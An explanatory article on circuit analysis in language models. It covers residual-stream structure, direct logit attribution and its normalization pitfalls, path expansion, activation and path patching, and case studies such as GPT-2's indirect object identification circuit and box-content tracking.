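# Circuit analysis: tracing how an intermediate state contributes to a language model's output

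## What does it mean to trace an intermediate state to the output?

Circuit analysis is a way of explaining how a language model arrives at a particular output. A language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. Between the input and the scores, it computes many thousands of vectors (long lists of numbers). A researcher picks one of these vectors, or part of one, and traces its influence through the rest of the network to the scores. Circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior.

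In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave one of Anthropic's Claude models the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model continued with "8". A person would get there in two steps, first spider and then eight, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An open Qwen model also answers this question correctly, with no written reasoning, in *jacobian lens*, a post from Neuronpedia, an online platform for inspecting model internals. If there is a middle step, it happens inside the network. But a model could also have learned to associate "legs" and "webs" directly with "8", without using the concept of a spider. The output would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires tracing how the model produced it.

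### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up a vector for each token in a learned table called the embedding. The model then keeps one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. This vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

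Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream. Both parts only ever add. The stream at any layer therefore equals the embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have added to it.

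*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) proposes viewing the residual stream as a communication channel. The components around the stream do all the processing, and they read from it and write to it. A component reads by multiplying the stream by a learned matrix, which picks up some directions and not others, and writes by adding a vector to the stream. That vector stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, so layer 30 can read something that layer 5 wrote.

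Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. Each layer has several, working in parallel, and their outputs simply add. At position $t$ a head writes

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, h_s .$$

The weights $A_{t,s}$ determine which positions the head reads. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from position $t$ with a "key" vector from each position $s$ up to and including $t$, then scaling the results to sum to one. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from those positions and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, which matters for tracing because a state can affect a later head through either one. For example, the head might copy a state that stands for "spider", or that state might change where the head reads, in which case the head may copy something else.

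An MLP, by contrast, works on each position separately. It computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 ,$$

and each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron. The neuron measures how well the stream matches its row, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ suppresses weak or negative matches, and the neuron then adds its own column of $W_2$ to the stream in proportion to what is left. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, point out that heads and MLPs share this form: both match the stream against keys and add up the corresponding values. In a head the keys and values come from the text. In an MLP they are fixed weights, which is one reason to expect facts such as "spiders have eight legs" to sit largely in MLPs.

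Before a component reads the stream, the model normalizes it. Many models do this by dividing every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and then applying a learned rescaling. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so a large addition in one direction shrinks the relative weight of everything else. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often study a logit difference instead of a single logit. In this example, the difference is the logit of "8" minus the logit of an alternative such as "6".

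### States and circuits

An intermediate state is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one position, or a chosen part of that vector. The definition includes parts because a single vector represents many things at once (models seem to represent more concepts than the vector has dimensions, which is called superposition). For example, a middle layer's vector at the token "webs" may represent an animal, a noun, the end of a clause and much else, but only the animal is relevant to the number of legs.

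Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are components, or smaller units within them, and its edges carry one node's output into another's input. In practice, a circuit is a hypothesis that a particular subset of components and edges produces some behavior. In a well-known example, which Chen and colleagues use as their test case, the model must complete text like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Earlier researchers attributed this behavior in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "Bob" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and still others copy the remaining name to the output.

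That circuit is meant to cover a whole family of sentences. Other work maps the computation behind one answer to one prompt, and Barez and colleagues distinguish these two aims. A graph for the spider prompt could be entirely correct and still show little about how the same model handles "the number of legs on the animal that makes honey".

To explain where a state came from, we find which heads and MLPs turned "spins webs" into a representation of a spider. Finding which later components read that state, and how they affect the logits, takes a separate investigation. A model can compute a state and then not use it at that location, so knowing how the state was formed isn't enough to establish how it affects the output.

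A claim about an intermediate state needs to specify a layer and a token position, because the state's effect on the output depends on both. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gave the model Qwen2.5-7B prompts that named a city and asked for the capital of its country, so the country was an unstated middle step. The experimenters replaced the whole state at the city's last token with the state from a city in a different country. Doing this after any of the tested layers from 4 to 12 changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84% of prompts. The figure fell to 72% at layer 16, 58% at layer 20 and zero at layer 24. At the last token of the prompt, replacement had almost no effect through layer 20 but changed the answer every time at layer 24, by which point the model had already worked out the capital. The state at the city's name may well still encode the country at layer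 24, but by then changing it no longer changes the answer.

### Direct, indirect and total contribution

The terms for describing a state's influence come from the study of cause and effect, particularly Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020) applied them to neurons and attention heads in language models, in a study of gender bias. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) then defined them for logits.

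The total contribution of a state is how far the logit moves when we change the state and let every later component recompute its output. The direct contribution is how far the logit moves when we change the state but hold every later component's output at its original value, so that the change can reach the unembedding only through the state's own path down the residual stream. The indirect contribution is how far the logit moves when we keep the state at its original value but give the later components the outputs they would have produced had the state changed.

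Invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that removing the "spider" part of a state lowers the logit difference between "8" and "6" by 3.0. With all later components frozen, the same removal lowers it by only 0.2. The remaining 2.8 went through heads and MLPs, and an account of the direct path alone would have missed nearly all of it. (The two parts add up exactly only if one also freezes the final normalization divisor.)

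Only a state at the last position can contribute directly to the output, because the model computes its prediction there and only attention heads move information between positions. A state at "webs" therefore has no direct contribution to the token after "is". If the model forms "spider" at "webs", at least one head has to move information from there to the end of the prompt.

The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. McGrath and colleagues give a toy example in which the output is $y = x + f(x)$, with $f(x) = -x$. The state $x$ has a direct effect on the output, but a later component cancels it, so the total effect is zero. They found partial cancellation in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its value from another prompt, later components changed their own outputs, which made up for about 70%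 of the lost logit at middle layers.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a simpler explanation for this apparent self-repair. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models and varied the strength of the main truth signal in steps instead of only deleting it. Of 81 downstream directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to it, and 52 of those pushed against it, even in the intact model. On this account, removing the signal also removes the opposition that was already there, and no new mechanism switches on to compensate. A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a state is unimportant, because it may be what is left when two large contributions nearly cancel.

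### Why finding information in a state is not enough

Researchers usually look for information in a state by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the vector. Even if a probe predicts "spider" from the state at "webs" with 99% accuracy, this doesn't show that the model uses that information to reach its answer.

One reason is that the prompt already determines what the probe is trained to predict. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that the input fixes everything in a deterministic model's states, so what matters is how the model organizes and uses that information. A sufficiently powerful probe could infer "spider" from traces of "spins" and "webs", even if the model had not. The same paper cites earlier work in which probes scored highly on properties that the model did not need for its task.

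Another reason is that a state can hold the same information twice. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a two-number example. Let the state be $h = (y, y)$, and suppose the model's later layers use only the second number while the probe uses the first. The probe then predicts $y$ perfectly from a number that doesn't affect the output. Deleting that number leaves the output unchanged, which could wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use $y$. When Jiang deleted a probe's direction from real networks, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. When Jiang instead removed directions until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random deletions of the same size. Deleting a variable did the most damage at a different layer from the one where it was easiest to read.

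Even the state that produces the answer can contain information the model doesn't use. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the right answer in 74% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly.

In what is probably the clearest example, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model Spanish passages with four kinds of task. A lens, meaning a fixed map from a state to a ranked list of words, showed "Spanish" at similar rates in all four. They then swapped the part of the state that represented Spanish with the part for French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text.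 Continuing in Spanish requires information about the language, so the model must have used some other encoding of it, and the encoding that the lens could read played no detectable part.

### From "spider" to "eight"

For tracing, a state is human-interpretable when a person can name what it stands for and predict what changing it does. The Spanish case shows why a name alone is not enough. A person can also predict a vector's effect on the logits by measuring it, without knowing what the vector represents. Barez and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a concept, which need not match any category that people have a word for.

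For the spider prompt, both halves of the test have some support. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the lens at middle layers. When they swapped its direction for that of "ant", the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs an ant has. They also considered whether the "spider" direction might already contain a little of "8", so that the swap introduced the new answer directly. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should work at the same depth. Across their two-hop prompts, swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%. On 50 such prompts, the intervention produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures could mean that the model took another route, or only that the chosen direction captured the middle step badly.

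Even the successful exchange is well short of a trace. Gurnee and colleagues applied it at every token position, so it doesn't locate the state that mattered. A trace would have to identify where "spider" is represented and at which layers, which heads carry it to the end of the prompt, and whether they copy the animal itself or something already derived from it. It would also have to identify the components that turn an animal into a number of legs, including any that make "8" less likely. Finally, it would have to measure each edge's contribution to the logit difference, to show how much of the answer came through the "spider" state and how much came directly from "legs" and "webs".

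## How much of a state's effect reaches the output directly?

The direct contribution is the easiest part of a state's influence to calculate, because only addition, one normalization and one matrix multiplication lie between the state and the logits. In the invented spider example, it was 0.2 out of 3.0. Researchers calculate it from a single run of the model, using direct logit attribution.

### Splitting the logit difference

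At the last position, the final residual stream $h_L$ equals the embedding $h_0$ plus the output $o_c$ of every component $c$. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the unembedding vectors of two tokens, $\gamma$ the learned rescaling in the final normalization, and $\rho$ the number by which that normalization divides. Define $u = \gamma \odot (w_A - w_B)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Then

$$\text{logit}_A - \text{logit}_B \;=\; \frac{u \cdot h_L}{\rho} \;=\; \frac{u \cdot h_0}{\rho} + \sum_c \frac{u \cdot o_c}{\rho}.$$

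Each component gets one term, which is positive if the component favors token A. An intermediate state $h_\ell$ at the last position is a partial sum of the same outputs, so its own term is $u \cdot h_\ell / \rho$. (The logit lens, a way of turning states into words, uses nearly the same calculation.)

Suppose a stream has only two entries, that $u = (2, -1)$ for "8" minus "6", and that four components write to it in this order:

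| Source | Output | $u \cdot$ output | Divided by $\rho = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.0 |
| Head 1 | (2, −1) | 5 | 1.0 |
| MLP 1 | (1, −1) | 3 | 0.6 |
| Head 2 | (−1, 1) | −3 | −0.6 |
| MLP 2 | (4, 0) | 8 | 1.6 |
| Final stream | (7, 1) | 13 | 2.6 |

The divisor is the root mean square of the final stream, $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$. The state after MLP 1 is (4, 0), and it contributes 1.6 directly. The two later components add the remaining 1.0. Some or all of that may be their response to the state, but the table can't show how much.

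An MLP's term divides further into one term for each neuron, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, and an attention head's term divides into one for each position the head reads. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up the per-position terms within each of two spans of a prompt and compares how much each span pushes the model toward a given next token.

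In a real model, the sum is close to the true value. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3.5-2B a prompt about an unchecked source, ending "The appropriate next action is to", and compared the logits of "verify" and "assume". The terms added up to 0.04 more than the true difference of 4.31. A small term for a component can be the sum of large opposing ones. The last layer's term was only +0.7, but when the paper split it by meaning, features for verifying and checking supplied +3.5, and most of that canceled against features for "assume" and similar verbs, among others.

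### When a direct term misleads

The split correctly accounts for the logit difference in the run that produced it. It predicts less reliably what would happen without a component, because removing one changes the divisor. Without MLP 2, the final stream becomes (3, 1) and the divisor becomes about 2.24. The logit difference falls from 2.6 to 2.24, a drop of only 0.36, although MLP 2's contribution in the table is 1.6. This two-entry example exaggerates the problem, since one component usually makes up a smaller share of a real stream.

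Even so, the error in real models can be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences. The average gap was 49% of the average true direct effect. They then fine-tuned the model to work with a fixed divisor, and the gap fell to zero. They measured single logits. I expect the error to be generally smaller for logit differences, because any shift that the divisor causes in both logits cancels.

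*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) supports this, at least for rankings. It measured direct effects by swapping in values from other prompts while the normalization ran normally, and the results differed from those of the simple projection only in magnitude.

A state's measured direct effect also depends on which alternative token the correct one is compared with. Adhikari (2025) trained a tiny model on a symbolic version of the Alice-and-Bob task in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. The model had one layer, two heads, no MLPs and no normalization, so its logits split exactly into a contribution from each component. One head wrote mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, which raises both names, while the other wrote mostly along their difference, which raises the right name and lowers the wrong one. The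 first head's contribution should nearly vanish in the logit difference between those two names. But that head helps raise both names above the other four in the vocabulary, and comparing the right name with one of those four would show this.

A more serious problem arises when later components erase what an earlier one wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six later heads mostly canceled the output of a first-layer head in a four-layer model, removing about 91% of it in the median case. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct attribution credits the first-layer head with favoring "bottom" over "top". The credit stayed the same when the researchers fed that head unrelated text, so the head was evidently not using anything about the cupboard. They recommend averaging over prompts with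 different correct answers, which cancels constant terms like this one, and checking the result with interventions.

Many components also affect the output indirectly, through other components. *InversionView* (2024) applied direct attribution to the heads in GPT-2's Alice-and-Bob circuit, and for most of them the expected name was not among the tokens they promoted. A head can signal to later heads which name to avoid without writing anything that the unembedding can use.

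### Paths through attention heads

States at earlier positions, such as "webs", reach the output only through heads. But if we freeze every attention weight at its value from the run, a head is also just a linear map, and the same bookkeeping extends backward through it. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. They worked it out for models with attention layers only and set normalization aside. With one layer, the logits at position $t$ are

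$$W_U W_E\, x_t \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\; W_U W^h_O W^h_V W_E\, x_s ,$$

where $x_s$ marks which token stands at position $s$, $W_E$ is the embedding and $W_U$ the unembedding. The first term is the path that skips every head. It depends only on the current token, so all it can encode is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term is a path through one head.

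Each head's paths involve two separate matrices. The query-key (QK) circuit, $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$, scores how strongly each token attends to each other token, and so determines $A$. The output-value (OV) circuit, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, gives the change in every logit when the head attends to a given token. Each matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 50,000 gives each one 2.5 billion entries.

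Elhage and colleagues point out that, because the QK and OV circuits are separate, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit connects "keep" with "in" and "at", the OV circuit connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay", and neither connects all three words.

In larger models, the useful rows and columns more often represent concepts than tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe a copying head's OV circuit as turning a feature for X into a feature that makes the model say X, and a previous-token head's OV circuit as turning X into "the previous token was X". For the spider prompt, one could multiply the "spider" direction by a head's $W_O W_V$ and check whether the result still resembles "spider" or already points toward "eight".

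The same multiplication works between any two components. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix an earlier component uses to write to the stream by the matrix a later one uses to read from it, and call the entries of the product virtual weights. Between two neurons, the virtual weight is the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second's input vector. If these are (2, −1) and (1, 3), the weight is −1, so activity in the first neuron lowers the second neuron's input. The weight doesn't depend on how many layers lie between them.

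With two attention layers, the expansion also has terms in which a second-layer head $h_2$ moves what a first-layer head $h_1$ has already moved. Each such pair acts like an extra head, with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W^{h_2}_O W^{h_2}_V W^{h_1}_O W^{h_1}_V$.

### Where the algebra stops being exact

Freezing the attention weights removes one of the two ways in which a state can affect a head. Elhage and colleagues' own best-known finding shows how much this can hide. In their two-layer models, some second-layer heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. They find the right place because a first-layer head has marked each position with the token before it. That mark enters through the keys, so it affects where the later head attends, and no path to the logits with frozen attention includes it. When the researchers removed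 all paths through two heads in a row while keeping attention frozen, the model's predictions got only slightly worse. Judged by that test alone, the first-layer head would seem to contribute little to the second. (Attribution graphs, which trace through learned features, usually freeze attention as well.)

MLPs are a harder obstacle because they are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and two earlier components contribute +2 and −3 to that input. The neuron outputs zero. Without the −3 it would output 2, and without the +2 it would still output zero, so there is no unique way to divide its output between the two components. One can still treat each active neuron as a new starting point and calculate its direct effect on the logits, but one can't use the algebra to trace a path exactly through the neuron to whatever activated it.

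Normalization also makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare, because each layer divides by a different number. Some models add a nonlinear step after the unembedding. He and colleagues left two Gemma-4 models out of one comparison because these models compress their logits at that step.

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. At each attention layer, a path either goes through one of $H$ heads or skips the layer, so $L$ layers give $(1+H)^L$ paths. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion. Letting each path also go through or skip every MLP doubles the options at each layer and brings the total to about 95 quadrillion. Most of these paths are long. Only 144 of the attention paths use exactly one head, and 9,504 use exactly two, so a researcher can list the short ones and hope that they matter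 most. Direct logit attribution avoids listing individual paths by grouping them according to the last component they pass through, which leaves 157 terms: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

### Large weights with no useful role

A large virtual weight between two interpretable parts of a model often doesn't mean that the model uses the connection. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

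They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a 4,096-token vocabulary and a residual stream of 256 entries. The model had no normalization, which kept the path algebra exact. Because the MLP's neurons are hard to interpret, they trained a transcoder, a wider substitute that imitates the MLP using 4,096 features, and accounted for its errors separately. They then computed all of the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million.

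There are too many weights for all of them to be independent. For example, the roughly 16.8 million connections from input tokens to output tokens come from multiplying two matrices that contain about 2.1 million numbers in total. Training can't change one connection without changing others, so some end up large by accident. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as those that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior, and they use two measures to find them.

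Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ leading to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[a^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right],$$

where $a$ is the activity of the weight's source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to $j$, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. A large weight can score near zero if other paths make its target very improbable whenever its source is active. Helpfulness is the average rise in prediction error when the experimenters remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

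The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", and ranking by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place, behind "T". The direct path favors "Mrs", the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION", but "E" wins because all three score it fairly high, so looking only at each path's top token would have missed it.

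A weight's size is sometimes a useful guide. One feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, and those weights were helpful. Across the model, though, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a better guide because the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, though those in the middle of the range were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the prediction error by only about 0.01, from 3.38.

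That still leaves many weights to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the model's parameter count. They suspect that a better choice of features would reduce the number. Their measures also require too much compute to apply in full to frontier models.

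For someone tracing "spider", a large virtual weight to a later neuron is therefore only a candidate edge. Working on one prompt at a time rules out connections whose source is inactive on that prompt, which was the original reason for building attribution graphs prompt by prompt. It doesn't rule out a case like "utions", whose source is active whenever "IN" appears.

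## How are the indirect routes through attention heads and MLPs found?

The exact algebra no longer applies when a state changes what a head attends to or passes through a nonlinear neuron. The "spider" state probably has to do at least one of these to lead to the output "8". Researchers trace such routes experimentally by changing a vector inside the model, letting the later components recompute their outputs, and measuring how much the logits change.

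### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching, which replaces a vector in one run of the model with its value from another run. On the spider prompt, it would go as follows.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the corrupted prompt has "makes honey" in place of "spins webs". The answers are 8 and 6. Both prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.
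2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal vectors.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one vector with its clean value. For example, replace the residual stream at "honey" after layer 10 with the one saved at "webs". All later components then compute from the new value.
4. Measure the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6".
5. Repeat for other layers, positions and components.

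Researchers usually put the result on a scale where 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean behavior:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is a logit difference. If the clean run gives +3, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run +2, then $R$ is 4/5, or 0.8. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, use this score and discard any pair of prompts whose denominator is below 0.5, because dividing by a number near zero would produce huge scores that dominate the average.

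A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. "Webs" and "honey" change the animal, so patching between them won't find the components that register that the question is about legs, or that a number should come next. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates where it stores the language. Ablation is less selective because setting a vector to zero removes everything in it, including constant values that later components may depend on.

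Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example from GPT-2 small on the Alice-and-Bob task, using a corrupted prompt in which Alice gives the drink instead of Bob. Patching the residual stream restores the right answer when it is done at the giver's name in early layers or at the last position in late layers. The position where patching works changes mainly at layers 7 and 8, so something there carries the relevant information to the end of the prompt. The experiment doesn't identify that information, which could be the giver's name or an already computed signal that the name is a repeat.

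### Restoring and corrupting

The steps above put clean vectors into a corrupted run. This is called "denoising", and it tests whether a clean vector is enough to restore the right answer. "Noising" puts corrupted vectors into a clean run, and it tests whether the clean vector is necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results for the same component.

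Suppose a neuron fires only when the stream contains both "spider" and a signal that the question is about legs, and the corrupted prompt lacks both. Restoring either one alone does nothing, because the other is still missing. Corrupting either one destroys the answer, so only corruption reveals both inputs. Now suppose two heads each carry "spider" to the end of the prompt, and either is enough. Corrupting one head changes nothing, because the other still works. Restoring either one brings the answer back.

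A successful restoration is also little evidence about which earlier components mattered. The clean output of a late MLP reflects what earlier components computed in the clean run. Restoring that output could bring back "8" even if the model needed a dozen earlier heads and MLPs to produce it.

Nguyen and colleagues found a case in which neither test worked well. They studied how models solve logic puzzles in written steps, and looked separately for heads that read the facts and rules and heads that decide the next step. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring 30 of the 1,024 heads recovered nearly all of the logit difference for choosing a premise or a rule. The reading heads generally had much weaker effects in both tests. The researchers suspect that many heads carry overlapping information, so restoring a few is not enough to recover the answer, and the model can still answer without them.

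### Path patching

Activation patching measures a vector's total contribution, because every later component responds to the change. To find out which of them matter, researchers use path patching, which changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it for attention heads. Their version takes four forward passes, meaning ordinary runs of the model from input to output:

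1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and all other heads fixed at their clean values. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, giving the receiver that recorded input and letting everything after it recompute. Measure the change in the logit difference.

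The receiver can be the final residual stream or a head's query, key or value input. Choosing one of these inputs separates a state's effect on where the head attends from its effect on what the head copies. In step 3, Wang and colleagues let the MLPs between sender and receiver recompute, so their "direct" paths can run through MLPs, unlike a direct contribution as defined earlier.

Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under activation patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Corrupting A changes B and the output in both cases, but corrupting just the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

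Nguyen and colleagues use a simpler version that leaves out the freezing in step 3. They corrupt one head, record how a later head's output changes, and insert that changed output into a clean run. They note that this can't show that the two heads communicate directly, because other heads or MLPs may have passed the change along. It also favors receivers that already have a strong effect on the output.

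Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that both add to a running sum:

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own copy turns this into

$$x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big).$$

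Setting only $x_3$ to the corrupted input tests whether the second layer uses the first layer's output. The first layer's own contribution to the sum stays intact, because it depends on $x_1$.

They used this to test Elhage and colleagues' account of induction heads, which are second-layer heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the simplest version of the account, the query and the value come straight from the tokens, and only the key depends on a first-layer head. The researchers kept those paths clean and corrupted all other paths into the induction heads. The clean paths explained only 28% of the heads' effect on prediction error. Also keeping more paths through first-layer heads clean raised this to 49%, so about half of the effect came from routes outside the expanded account.

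### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small does the Alice-and-Bob task, which they call indirect object identification. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of their sentences, by an average of 3.56 logits. Their corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no single right answer. They worked backward from the logits, at each step finding the senders for the heads they had just identified.

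| Heads, in order of discovery | Number | Receiver used in the search | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Final residual stream | Copy the right name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final residual stream | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Queries of the name movers | Turn attention away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads | Detect that a name has occurred before |
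| Induction | 4 | Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads | Detect the same thing in another way |
| Previous-token | 2 | Keys of the induction heads | Mark each position with the token before it |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final residual stream, with the name movers removed | Take over the copying |

The name movers were the easiest to explain. On average they put 59% of their attention on "Alice". To check that they copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the state at a name by each head's output-value matrix and projected the result onto the vocabulary. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

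Name movers copy whatever they attend to, so they have to attend to "Alice" rather than "Bob". The four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, Bob) direct their attention this way by changing their queries. Corrupting those paths made the name movers attend more to the first "Bob". Path algebra that holds attention fixed would miss this route.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals: which name to avoid, and where that name first appeared. To separate these, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that reversed one signal or both. The resulting logit difference was roughly

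$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,N,$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $N$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is correct, random or reversed. The position therefore mattered more than twice as much as the name. Much of what reaches the name movers is a pointer to a place in the text, and someone searching that state for the word "Bob" would find only the weaker signal.

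The researchers were surprised to find backup heads. When they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to write the right name and one negative head had switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. Removing a signal may also remove the opposition to it, which would explain part of this recovery but not the backup heads' increased contributions.

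The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model avoids a name because it is repeated, repeating "Alice" as well should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Alice had a good day" in the middle made the model prefer the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about Bob instead lowered the rate to 0.4%.

The account covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs run normally throughout and left the role of the MLPs for future work. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them together destroyed the behavior.

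Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This is well below 99.3%, perhaps because the right name has to beat every other token, not just the other name. The circuit is now too well known to be a good test of automated researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, a 2025 model, listed the main types of head and cited the published head numbers, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

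### Tracking the contents of boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used path patching to study prompts about objects in seven boxes. A description gives the initial contents ("the peach is in Box 1"), later sentences change them ("Put the watch into Box 1"), and the model has to complete "Box 1 contains the". Most of the analysis used CodeLlama-13B, which has roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

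Tang and colleagues scored each head by how much patching its output changed the log probability of the right object, relative to the original value. Working backward from the answer, they found four groups of heads:

- Group A, in later layers at the last token, attends to the right object and raises its logit.
- Group B, in middle layers at the last token, attends to the box number in the question and sends group A the object's position.
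- Group C, in middle layers at that box number, attends to the earlier mention of the same number and sends positional information to group B.
- Group D, in early layers at the earlier mention, reads the phrase about the box and sends the object's position to group C.

As in GPT-2 small, most of the route carries only a pointer to the object. The object itself enters at the end, when group A attends to it. A researcher who looked for "watch" in group B's output would probably not find it, even though that output determines whether the model answers "watch".

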